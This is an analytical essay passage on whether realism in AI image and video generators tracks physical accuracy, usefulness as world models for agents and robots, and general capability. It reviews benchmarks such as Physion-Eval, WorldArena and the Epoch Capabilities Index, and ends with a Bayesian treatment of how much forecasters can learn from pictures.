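Zhang and colleagues separately tested 16 untrained viewers, who judged whether real and generated clips were physically realistic. The generated clips had all been chosen because they contained clear errors. Across the five models, viewers accepted real clips more often than generated ones by 24.9 to 37.1 percentage points in scenes shown from an onlooker's position and by 48.4 to 61.8 points in first-person scenes. With equal numbers of real and generated clips, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, or about 62–69% for onlooker scenes and 74–81% for first-person scenes. The viewers did much better than chance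 but still accepted many clips showing impossible events, so a high realism rating from ordinary viewers is weak evidence that the physics is right.

AI judges were worse. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the errors in more than 74.4% of the faulty onlooker videos and 90.1% of the first-person ones. This is a reason for caution about any study that uses a language model to judge video, including the January 2025 realism test, which used an older Gemini.

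### Video models that solve puzzles

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), the study of Veo 3 that Stanford's AI Index cited. Kevin Swersky, Priyank Jaini and Robert Geirhos worked on both this study and Physics-IQ. "Zero-shot" means without training on the task. The researchers gave Veo 3 an opening picture and a written instruction, and treated the resulting video as its answer. Veo 3 could outline objects, detect edges, show which things float, simulate the use of tools and trace a route through a maze.

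Veo 3 was also far better than its predecessor. On 5 × 5 mazes, it found a valid route within ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Ten attempts is generous, because if every maze were equally hard, a 14% chance of success on each attempt would be enough to reach 78% within ten (1 − 0.86¹⁰). Even so, a program that only reproduced familiar-looking footage would be unlikely to avoid the walls.

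Work in 2026 extended the idea. GenCeption and Vision Banana showed that a little extra training can turn a generator into a competitive tool for analysing scenes. Other researchers built a suite of over 10 million synthetic clips from 200 tasks. Many of the tasks involve physical reasoning, and some are puzzles such as Sudoku. Rädsch and colleagues describe the suite as the largest benchmark of its kind.

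These results are compatible with the high error rates. A model can have learned that wood floats and still generate a video in which a knife passes through a tomato without cutting it. For an agent that acts on a model's predictions, the error rates in Physion-Eval matter at least as much as the abilities that video models sometimes show in the puzzle studies.

### Planning with imagined futures

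Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, measured usefulness directly. They connected video generators and other world models to agents in simulated buildings and on a simulated robot arm, and counted how often the agents succeeded. This is closed-loop evaluation, because each action changes what the agent observes next. In one task, an agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. It repeats the following steps:

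1. Propose. The agent suggests several plans, such as walking round the left or the right side of a sofa.
2. Simulate. The world model generates the views that each plan would lead to.
3. Revise. The agent scores the imagined results and chooses or adjusts a plan.
4. Act. The agent carries out its decision, receives a real view from the simulated building, and starts again.

The agent made its decisions using a large model that processes images and text. Without a world model, it identified the object in 50.27% of 551 trials. With Runway's Gen-4 as the world model, its success rate rose to 64.79%, which is about 80 more trials, and the average number of steps fell from 6.24 to 4.06. The table also gives results for a task in which the agent had to find where a photograph was taken. The extra training used recordings of actions and the views that followed them.

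| World model | Recognition, as released | Recognition, after extra training | Navigation, as released | Navigation, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.27% | – | 35.42% | – |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 57.71% | 60.98% | 40.28% | 43.05% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.26% | 62.61% | 38.19% | 45.14% |
| Wan 2.2 (larger version) | 59.53% | 62.43% | 43.05% | 46.53% |
| Runway Gen-4 | 64.79% | – | – | – |

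Generating more futures per trial also improved recognition, which rose from 53.36% to 60.98% when the trained version of Stable Video Diffusion generated an average of 11 instead of 3.

The gains were much smaller for the robot arm. The best world model raised the stronger controller's success rate from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four more successes in 200 attempts. A weaker controller improved from 24.0% to 44.7%, which only matched the stronger controller without a world model. Predicting how a room will look from another angle is easier than predicting how a gripper will push, squeeze or miss an object.

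Visual quality did not predict which world models helped agents most. Zhang and colleagues scored visual quality with two networks trained to predict human preferences. They found that success was more clearly related to "controllability", which they measured by comparing the predicted views with the views the agent actually got. Despite the name, any accurate prediction of the scene raises this score. An attractive picture of a kitchen is of little use to an agent if it shows the door on the wrong side. The contrast between visual quality and controllability resembles Blau and Michaeli's distinction between perceptual quality and distortion.

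Gen-4 complicates the conclusion that control matters more than quality. It took only text instructions and had no extra training, yet it beat every model trained on actions. A strong general video generator can apparently make up for crude controls, though Runway does not disclose enough about Gen-4 to explain how.

### A video score and robot success

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 world models on videos of a two-armed robot and gave each model an EWMScore, the average of 16 video measures. The score correlated strongly with people's ratings of the videos (r = 0.825), moderately with the videos' value as training data (0.600) and weakly with success at planning actions (0.360).

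Researchers tested generated video as training data by having each world model produce 25 examples of a task and using them to train a policy, the program that controls a robot. With examples from a model called WoW, the policy adjusted a bottle in 45% of attempts and rang a bell in 71%. With real data it succeeded in 77% and 66%, and with no training on the tasks, in only 2% and 5%. The generated video was therefore a good substitute for real data in the bell task but a poor one in the bottle task.

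In a test of planning, each model's predicted video was converted into robot movements. No model succeeded in more than 20% of attempts at the bottle task or 35% at the bell task.

Only three of EWMScore's 16 parts concern visual quality. The others cover motion, consistency, physical behaviour, depth and instruction following. A higher score could come from sharper frames or from more accurate arm movement, and the 0.360 correlation cannot separate the two. It therefore doesn't show that realism fails to help robots, although people often cite it as evidence of this.

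The separate measures are more informative. The follow-up paper, *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports that the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual quality, but the specialised models Ctrl-World and IRASim predicted the path of the robot's arm more than three times as accurately.

### Training and testing robots in generated worlds

WorldArena 2.0 also directly tests Google DeepMind's idea, though with specialised robot models rather than Genie. Jin and colleagues trained policies in seven generated worlds and then tested them in a conventional simulator. Training in the best generated world for each task raised the success rate from 43.75% to 75.00% at ringing a bell and from 55.08% to 70.70% at adjusting a bottle. Training in the conventional simulator itself produced success rates of 87.30% and 78.90%, respectively.

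Policies improved in all 42 combinations of world, task and reward method. The size of the gains is less certain because Jin and colleagues reported each policy's best result during training, which favours chance high scores. In a small pilot with a real robot, practice in two of the generated worlds raised average progress on lifting a bottle from 10% to 25% in one case and 30% in the other. Otherwise, success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on real robots, where several world models scored close to zero.

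Generated worlds can also help test robots. Repeated trials on a physical robot are slow, so researchers would like to run a policy in a world model and use its success rate there as an estimate. This requires the world model to depict failures accurately. If a gripper misses a banana and the next frames show the banana rising with it, the video may look perfect, but the trial would be wrongly counted as a success.

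In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by adding failed attempts to the training data. They collected these in a physics simulator by slightly shifting the robot's arm during recordings of successful grasps. ProWorld also predicts the positions of the robot's joints, which many policies need in addition to camera images. After the first frame, the policy receives only ProWorld's predictions.

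Wang and colleagues compared success rates in ProWorld with those on real robots for three policies and four tasks. Over the 12 combinations the correlation was 0.95, against 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. The best-fitting line was

success in ProWorld = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points.

A policy that always failed in reality would therefore appear to succeed about 10% of the time. Without the added failures, the figure was about 18%. ProWorld benefited from further training beforehand on recordings from the same kind of robot and tasks. It is still the strongest evidence so far that a generated world can substitute for a real one, at least for ranking policies on familiar tasks.

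Among six models compared on WorldArena, ProWorld ranked fifth for image quality but first for the accuracy of the arm's path, so its success owed little to image quality.

### How much the correlations can show

Most of these correlations rest on very few models. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of cases, and convert the results back. Shang and colleagues published training-data and planning results for only six of their 14 models, so n is taken as 6 for those rows.

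| Comparison | Cases | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism and physics score (Physics-IQ, 2025) | 8 | −0.46 | −0.88 to 0.36 |
| EWMScore and human ratings (WorldArena) | 14 | 0.825 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| EWMScore and value as training data (WorldArena) | 6 | 0.600 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| EWMScore and action planning (WorldArena) | 6 | 0.360 | −0.64 to 0.91 |
| Success in ProWorld and on real robots | 12 | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.99 |

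The ranges are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if related models, and repeated uses of the same policy, were independent cases. Even so, the two WorldArena results for usefulness are compatible with almost anything from a moderate negative relationship to a very strong positive one. They also don't establish that the score predicts training value better than it predicts planning. But the Physics-IQ result is evidence against a strong positive relationship among 2024 models, if one accepts Sora's score and Gemini's judgment of realism.

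In samples this small, the lack of a significant correlation is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. If the true correlation between realism and physical accuracy were 0.5, a study of eight models would have less than a 25% chance of detecting it. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance.

The published WorldArena results show how unstable correlations are in such small samples. Across the six models tested as sources of training data, the average success of the trained policies has a correlation of 0.83 with image quality, which reflects sharpness and freedom from noise, but only about 0.01 with aesthetic quality, which reflects lighting and colour. Both are reasonable measures of how good a video looks, so someone who calculated only one of the correlations could have concluded either that appearance is closely related to policy success or that it is unrelated.

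### Realism as one requirement among several

Many clear counterexamples show that realism is not sufficient. The candle that appeared from nowhere is one, but an experiment by Jin and colleagues is a better one because it used true images of the future. When they gave these images to a robot's controller as it adjusted a bottle, the robot succeeded 66% of the time. It succeeded 32% of the time with no images of the future, and 33% with the true images in shuffled order. The shuffled images were useless even though each was as realistic as the simulator could make it.

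None of these studies supports the much stronger claim that realism is irrelevant. A policy trained on camera images may not work on generated images that look too different. An agent also cannot identify a mug that the world model has drawn as a brown smear. Genie Envisioner, a robot model unrelated to Google's Genie, had by far the lowest image quality of the 14 models in WorldArena. Shang and colleagues tested videos from six models as training data, and Genie Envisioner's were the least useful.

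The choice of models may also hide part of the effect. The six models did not include Veo 3.1 or Wan 2.6, which people rated highest, so the comparison covers only part of the range of realism. A more direct experiment would blur the frames of one accurate world model by increasing amounts while leaving the predicted movements unchanged. If agents began to do worse only past a certain amount of blur, that amount would show how much realism the task requires.

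## Whether image quality tracks general capability, and what forecasters can infer

Forecasters can test whether image quality tracks general AI capability by ranking companies' models on each and comparing the rankings. The capability ranking needs a measure that covers many kinds of work and stays useful when individual tests saturate. The research group Epoch AI publishes such a measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks.

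Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4o, with an estimated capability of 1.77, would score about 33%. GPT-5, at 2.65, would score about 88%. A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' results connect the tests. Epoch AI rescales the results so that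 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. They cite Greg Burnham, who found a second pattern in the scores and called it "Claudiness". It combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Visual skill is therefore one of the abilities in which companies' models depart from the general trend. The single number still accounts for about 85% of the variation in the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 62% for a typical individual benchmark.

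None of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues cite tests image generation, though some test how well models interpret pictures and video. Epoch AI leaves out arena ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. It also warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their own field. Other accounts of general capability do include image generation; Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave it 3% of their total. Its absence from the index is useful for this comparison, because any correlation between the index and image quality can't come from counting image generation in both.

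### Companies ranked by images and by general capability

Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks 165 image models by users' votes. The table shows each company's best image rating in September 2026 next to its highest index score in Epoch AI's data from September 1.

| Company | Highest index score | Best image rating | Place among image models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | – | – |
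| OpenAI | 161.7 | 1,195 | 1 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | – | – |
| Google | 157.1 | 1,124 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 1,088 | 14 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 156.2 | 1,153 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 532 | 164 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 1,112 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 152.0 | 889 | 104 |
| MiniMax | 147.8 | 861 | 124 |
| NVIDIA | 143.1 | 993 | 48 |
| Microsoft | 131.0 (a 2024 model) | 1,148 | 5 |
| ByteDance | – | 1,079 | 15 |
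| Black Forest Labs | – | 1,027 | 22 |
| Midjourney | – | 878 | 112 |

OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and Alibaba do well in both columns. Anthropic has the highest index score but has no image generator in the ranking. Its lead over OpenAI on the index is too small to be reliable, but Anthropic was still doing well in November, when Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

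Nine companies have both a 2026 model in the index and an image generator in the ranking. Their ranks on the two lists have a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical orders. With so few companies, the 95% range is wide, from about 0 to 0.93. DeepSeek's two ranks differ the most, and its only ranked image model dates from January 2025. Without DeepSeek, the correlation is 0.81.

These figures leave out companies that do only one kind of work, which are the most likely to break the pattern. Anthropic, Moonshot, Thinking Machines and Mistral AI have 2026 models in the index but no ranked image generator, so someone using image quality to find the most capable AI would have missed Anthropic altogether. If these four companies share last place for images, the correlation across 13 companies falls to 0.24. That ranking is harsh, since a company that hasn't released an image generator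 may well be able to build one.

The specialists have the opposite profile. Black Forest Labs and Midjourney make well-known image generators but have no models in the index. Specialists used to rank higher. When Artificial Analysis opened its arena, Midjourney v6 beat more than a dozen other models, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. In December 2025, a Black Forest Labs model ranked fourth on LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena*, behind only models from OpenAI and Google. By September 2026, companies that also develop language models held the top 21 places on Artificial Analysis.

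One likely reason is that voters judge pictures against a description, and language models help a system follow descriptions. A high image rating may therefore be better evidence of a company's general strength now than it was in 2024, though not because of greater realism. The specialists' decline is also uneven. In a ranking for artistic images published by Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, on November 29, the image company Reve came tenth, 21 points ahead of Google's best model. Midjourney's low place is weak evidence about its current work, because its newest model on Artificial Analysis dates from April 2025.

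Microsoft is harder to classify because its image generators are among the best, but its highest score in the index belongs to Phi-4, a small language model from December 2024. ByteDance also develops language models, but Epoch AI's data include none of them. In both cases, the gap reflects which models have index scores, so it is not evidence of weak general capability.

In video, Kling, Runway, Luma and Pika all ranked 16th or lower on Arena in March 2026, behind larger companies. The top of the ranking changed within two months. ByteDance's best rating rose from 1,255 to 1,457, and on May 12 it ranked first, with Alibaba second at 1,435 and OpenAI fourth at 1,368. Alibaba's best language model then scored 149.4 on the index, against 161.7 for OpenAI's. The index's frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Alibaba led OpenAI in video while trailing it by most of a year in general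 capability. The companies' priorities explain part of this. The DeepLearning.AI article *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that OpenAI was retreating from video as ByteDance took the lead.

### Images and general capability year by year

Rankings of companies don't show whether the field's visual progress follows its general progress, which is the version of the claim that matters most to forecasters. Artificial Analysis still rates many old image models, so forecasters can compare the best image model available at the end of each year with the highest index score at that date.

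| Date | Best-rated image model | Image rating | Highest index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 126.2 (GPT-4) |
| End of 2024 | Imagen 3 | 915 | 142.7 (o1) |
| End of 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1,105 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

The correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.95, but almost any two quantities that rise every year will correlate strongly. The total number of people who had ever bought an electric car would probably correlate about as well with either column. A better test is whether the two sets of scores rise fastest at the same times.

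The best image rating and the index did not make their largest gains in the same year. In 2024 the image rating rose by only 41 points, so the new leader would win about 56% of votes against the old one, while the index rose by 16.5 points, its largest gain in the table. In 2025 the image rating rose by 190 points, enough for the new leader to win 75% of votes, and the index rose by 12.4. Someone who followed only image ratings would have thought that AI progressed slowly in 2024 and very fast in 2025.

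The index rose so much in 2024 because of reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. The first appeared that September. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before then and 14 a year afterwards. Image generators got no comparable boost until the spring of 2025, when OpenAI and Google released systems in which a language model produces the picture itself. OpenAI's first such model, GPT Image 1, is rated 1,010, which is 95 points above the best image model of 2024. Image ratings were plausibly catching up with earlier progress in language models. If so, they would be a poor early warning of general progress.

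Three yearly changes are too few to establish a lag. The list may also lack some older models, and the size of a gain depends on the arena. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the company's previous image model, but the same two models are 45 points apart on Artificial Analysis. A difference that size could change the result for 2024, when the measured gain was small, but it could hardly make the slowest year for images the fastest.

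### Shared causes and cheap realism

If image quality and general capability rise together because they share causes, the obvious candidates are computation, data, network designs and skilled researchers. The two share some of these causes much more than others.

More computation improves both image quality and general capability. Training takes more computation when a network has more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or learns from more data. Meta's LLaMA language models of 2023 came in four sizes, and their index scores rise steadily from 96 for the version with 7 billion parameters to 110 for the one with 65 billion. Black Forest Labs released its image generator FLUX.2 klein in two sizes in January 2026, and the version with 4 billion parameters is rated 861, while the one with 9 billion is rated 941. A company that buys more chips can therefore expect better language models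 and better image generators.

But good pictures need much less computation. FLUX.2 klein's larger version is rated 165 points above DALL-E 3, OpenAI's leading image generator in 2023, and would win about 72% of votes against it. For comparison, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 downloadable reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A model's size is only a rough guide to the computation used to train it, and may understate the computation behind a small image generator if it learned partly from a larger one.

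Good pictures are also cheap to make. In September 2026, Meta charged $10 for 1,000 pictures from Muse Image, the seventh-ranked model, while OpenAI charged about $211 for the same number from its top-rated model. OpenAI's model would win about 62% of votes against Muse Image. Prices reflect business decisions as well as costs, but a gap this large suggests that a company can get close to the best image quality with a modest system.

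If photorealism required as much computation as the best language models, a photorealistic image would be good evidence that its maker had a great deal of computation, and probably other strong models. But if a small company can reach nearly the same quality with a small network, the image is much weaker evidence of either.

Training data is the weakest of the shared causes. Better photographs don't improve a model's ability to write software, and most of the text that language models learn from doesn't help image generators render skin texture. The main overlap is in captions, which language models now write for training image generators.

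Image generators and language models have become more alike in design. Professor Ethan Mollick described the change in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, in 2025. Until then, chatbots usually passed image requests to a separate diffusion model. In newer systems, the language model makes the image itself, adding small patches of colour one after another, much as it adds words. Improving the language model can then improve the pictures directly, which is the strongest reason to expect image quality and general capability to move together in future.

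A company can move researchers and chips between image generation and work on general capability, so its priorities can make it much stronger in one than the other. DeepSeek, for example, has built some of the best openly available language models, with an index score of 155.2, but its only ranked image generator is second from last. Its researchers could presumably have done better if the company had made images a priority.

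### Pictures that language models draw in code

A language model can also draw by writing a program that places lines and shapes at chosen coordinates. Other software then turns the program into a picture. The results usually look crude, but they may be better evidence of general capability than a photorealistic image.

Suppose a model has to draw a pelican on a bicycle. It might put two wheels of radius 1 at (0, 0) and (3, 0). The pedals then have to go between the wheels, perhaps at (1.4, 0), and the saddle above and slightly behind them, at about (1, 1.8). The pelican's body has to rest on the saddle, and its legs have to be about 2 units long to reach the pedals. If the model raises the saddle, it also has to raise the body and lengthen the legs. A wrong number can leave the bird floating above the bicycle, and the drawing has no fur, shadow or soft background to distract from the mistake.

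The best-known drawing of this kind is a unicorn that GPT-4 made in 2023 using TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams. Ethan Mollick recounts in One Useful Thing that an influential paper presented it as a sign that language models might have a "spark" of AGI. Mollick's test is "otter on a plane using wifi", and he had "a little less luck" when he asked GPT-4 to draw that in TikZ. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, although it took "on a plane" literally and put the otter on the wing.

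Mollick gave Midjourney the same otter prompt over several years. At the start of 2022 the otter's fur looked melted. In 2023 the animal was photorealistic, but the keyboard and the aeroplane windows were still odd. Midjourney could produce convincing fur before it could arrange objects convincingly. When a model draws by writing code, it doesn't have to render realistic fur, so the quality of the drawing depends almost entirely on the arrangement.

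These drawings are also informative because they come from the same language model that writes software and answers questions, so its success can't come from a separate image generator. And TikZ is so badly suited to drawing animals that there are few examples to copy. By Chollet's standard, a skill that a model shows with little relevant experience is better evidence of intelligence than one it learned from millions of pictures. In a stricter test, using the hard prompts of Hu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra also did better by writing code than any image generator did.

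Mollick says that drawing in code leaves a model with no learned image patterns to rely on. That is doubtful for recent models. Gemini 2.5 Pro processes images as well as text, so it may have learned what an otter looks like from photographs. Drawings by hand-picked models are also a small sample. Mollick chose the best of four attempts for the pictures in his article and judged them by eye. A forecaster would do better to collect many drawings of different subjects and have people count specific errors, such as legs that don't meet the body.

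Publicity is a bigger threat. The developer Simon Willison asks new language models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a common format for pictures made of shapes. The test became popular because the request was unusual, but that popularity has made the request more common. As with the prompts in Alexander's bet, the results can end up in training data, or a developer could train a model specifically on pelicans and bicycles. The drawing would then improve even if the model got no better at arranging objects.

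A simple check is to ask for a similar but little-known picture, such as a heron on a scooter. If a model draws pelicans much better than herons, it has probably learned the test. If both improve from one model to the next, the better pelican is still some evidence of broader progress. The check works only while the new request stays obscure, so testers need a supply of new requests and should publish them only after the models have drawn them.

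### Perplexity as a rival yardstick

OpenAI has proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which requires neither images nor benchmarks. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts unseen text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had four equally likely options. Its logarithm, called the loss, is the text counterpart of the log-likelihood that Theis and colleagues examined for images. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. He objected to using it as the basis for a limit on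 AI, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could game it, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of what loss misses, noting that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimated that, among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, index scores still rise by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best such models improve overall. Perplexity is therefore also incomplete, but it is a better measure of general progress than image quality, because it describes the language model itself rather than a separate product that the same company may not sell.

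### How far a picture should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem gives a way to say how much a piece of visual evidence is worth. A forecaster compares two hypotheses, for example that AI is making fast general progress and that the gains are confined to images. The rule is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | fast general progress) / P(evidence | gains confined to images).

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster considers fast general progress and gains confined to images equally likely, then sees a jump in realism. The jump might have a probability of 0.9 if general progress is fast and 0.75 if the gains are confined to images, because better photographs and cheap specialist networks can produce one too. The odds of fast general progress become 0.9/0.75, or 1.2 to 1, so the forecaster's belief in it rises only from 50% to about 55%.

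Now suppose the evidence is instead a series of good code drawings of subjects nobody had used as a test before. This evidence might have a probability of 0.6 under fast general progress and 0.2 otherwise. The new odds are 3 to 1, so belief rises to 75%. This evidence is less probable under fast progress than the earlier evidence, but it is stronger because it would be much more surprising without such progress.

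The table also shows what the forecaster should believe if the expected evidence fails to appear.

| Observation | Probability if general progress is fast | Probability if gains are confined to images | Belief in fast general progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in realism | 0.90 | 0.75 | 55% |
| No jump in realism | 0.10 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Good code drawings of new subjects | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| No such drawings | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |

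With these numbers, a missing jump in realism would move the forecast nearly five times as far as a jump would. Someone who applied them to the small image gains of 2024 would have cut their belief in fast general progress to 29%, in the year when the index rose fastest. The record therefore supports a figure lower than 0.9. If the probability of a jump were 0.7 with fast general progress and 0.6 without it, seeing a jump would raise belief to 54%, and not seeing one would lower it to 43%. If the measure is saturated, a flat score is about equally likely under both hypotheses and should hardly move the forecast.

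Six or so independent jumps in realism would match the evidence from the code drawings, since 1.2⁶ is almost 3. But jumps are rarely independent, because companies copy one another's methods. Once one company produces realistic images, a second is quite likely to follow whether or not AI is advancing elsewhere. If the second jump had a probability of 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.90 under the other, it would multiply the odds by only 1.06.

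The same problem arises when a forecaster combines different kinds of evidence. If the jump in realism and the code drawings were independent under each hypothesis, together they would give odds of 1.2 × 3, or 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. But a company might release one new language model that improves both its image generator and its drawings in code. Counting the two improvements as independent evidence would then overstate what the forecaster has learned.

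Publicity and cheaper methods can both raise the second probability in the ratio, so good images may become weaker evidence each year even as their quality improves. Once developers have trained their models on pelicans, a good pelican might have a probability of 0.95 under either hypothesis, and a forecaster who starts at 50% should stay there. If small specialist networks make a jump in realism more likely without general progress, raising that probability from 0.75 to 0.85, a jump moves the forecaster only from 50% to 51%.

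How much a forecaster can learn from a picture also depends on what they already know. Someone who has read the results of direct tests of mathematics, software and unfamiliar puzzles might already be 95% confident that general progress is fast. A jump in realism would raise that to about 96%, and only if the test results didn't already reflect whatever caused the jump. Pictures are most useful when direct test results are missing, for example when a company publishes only sample images from an unreleased system, although the company chooses which images to show.
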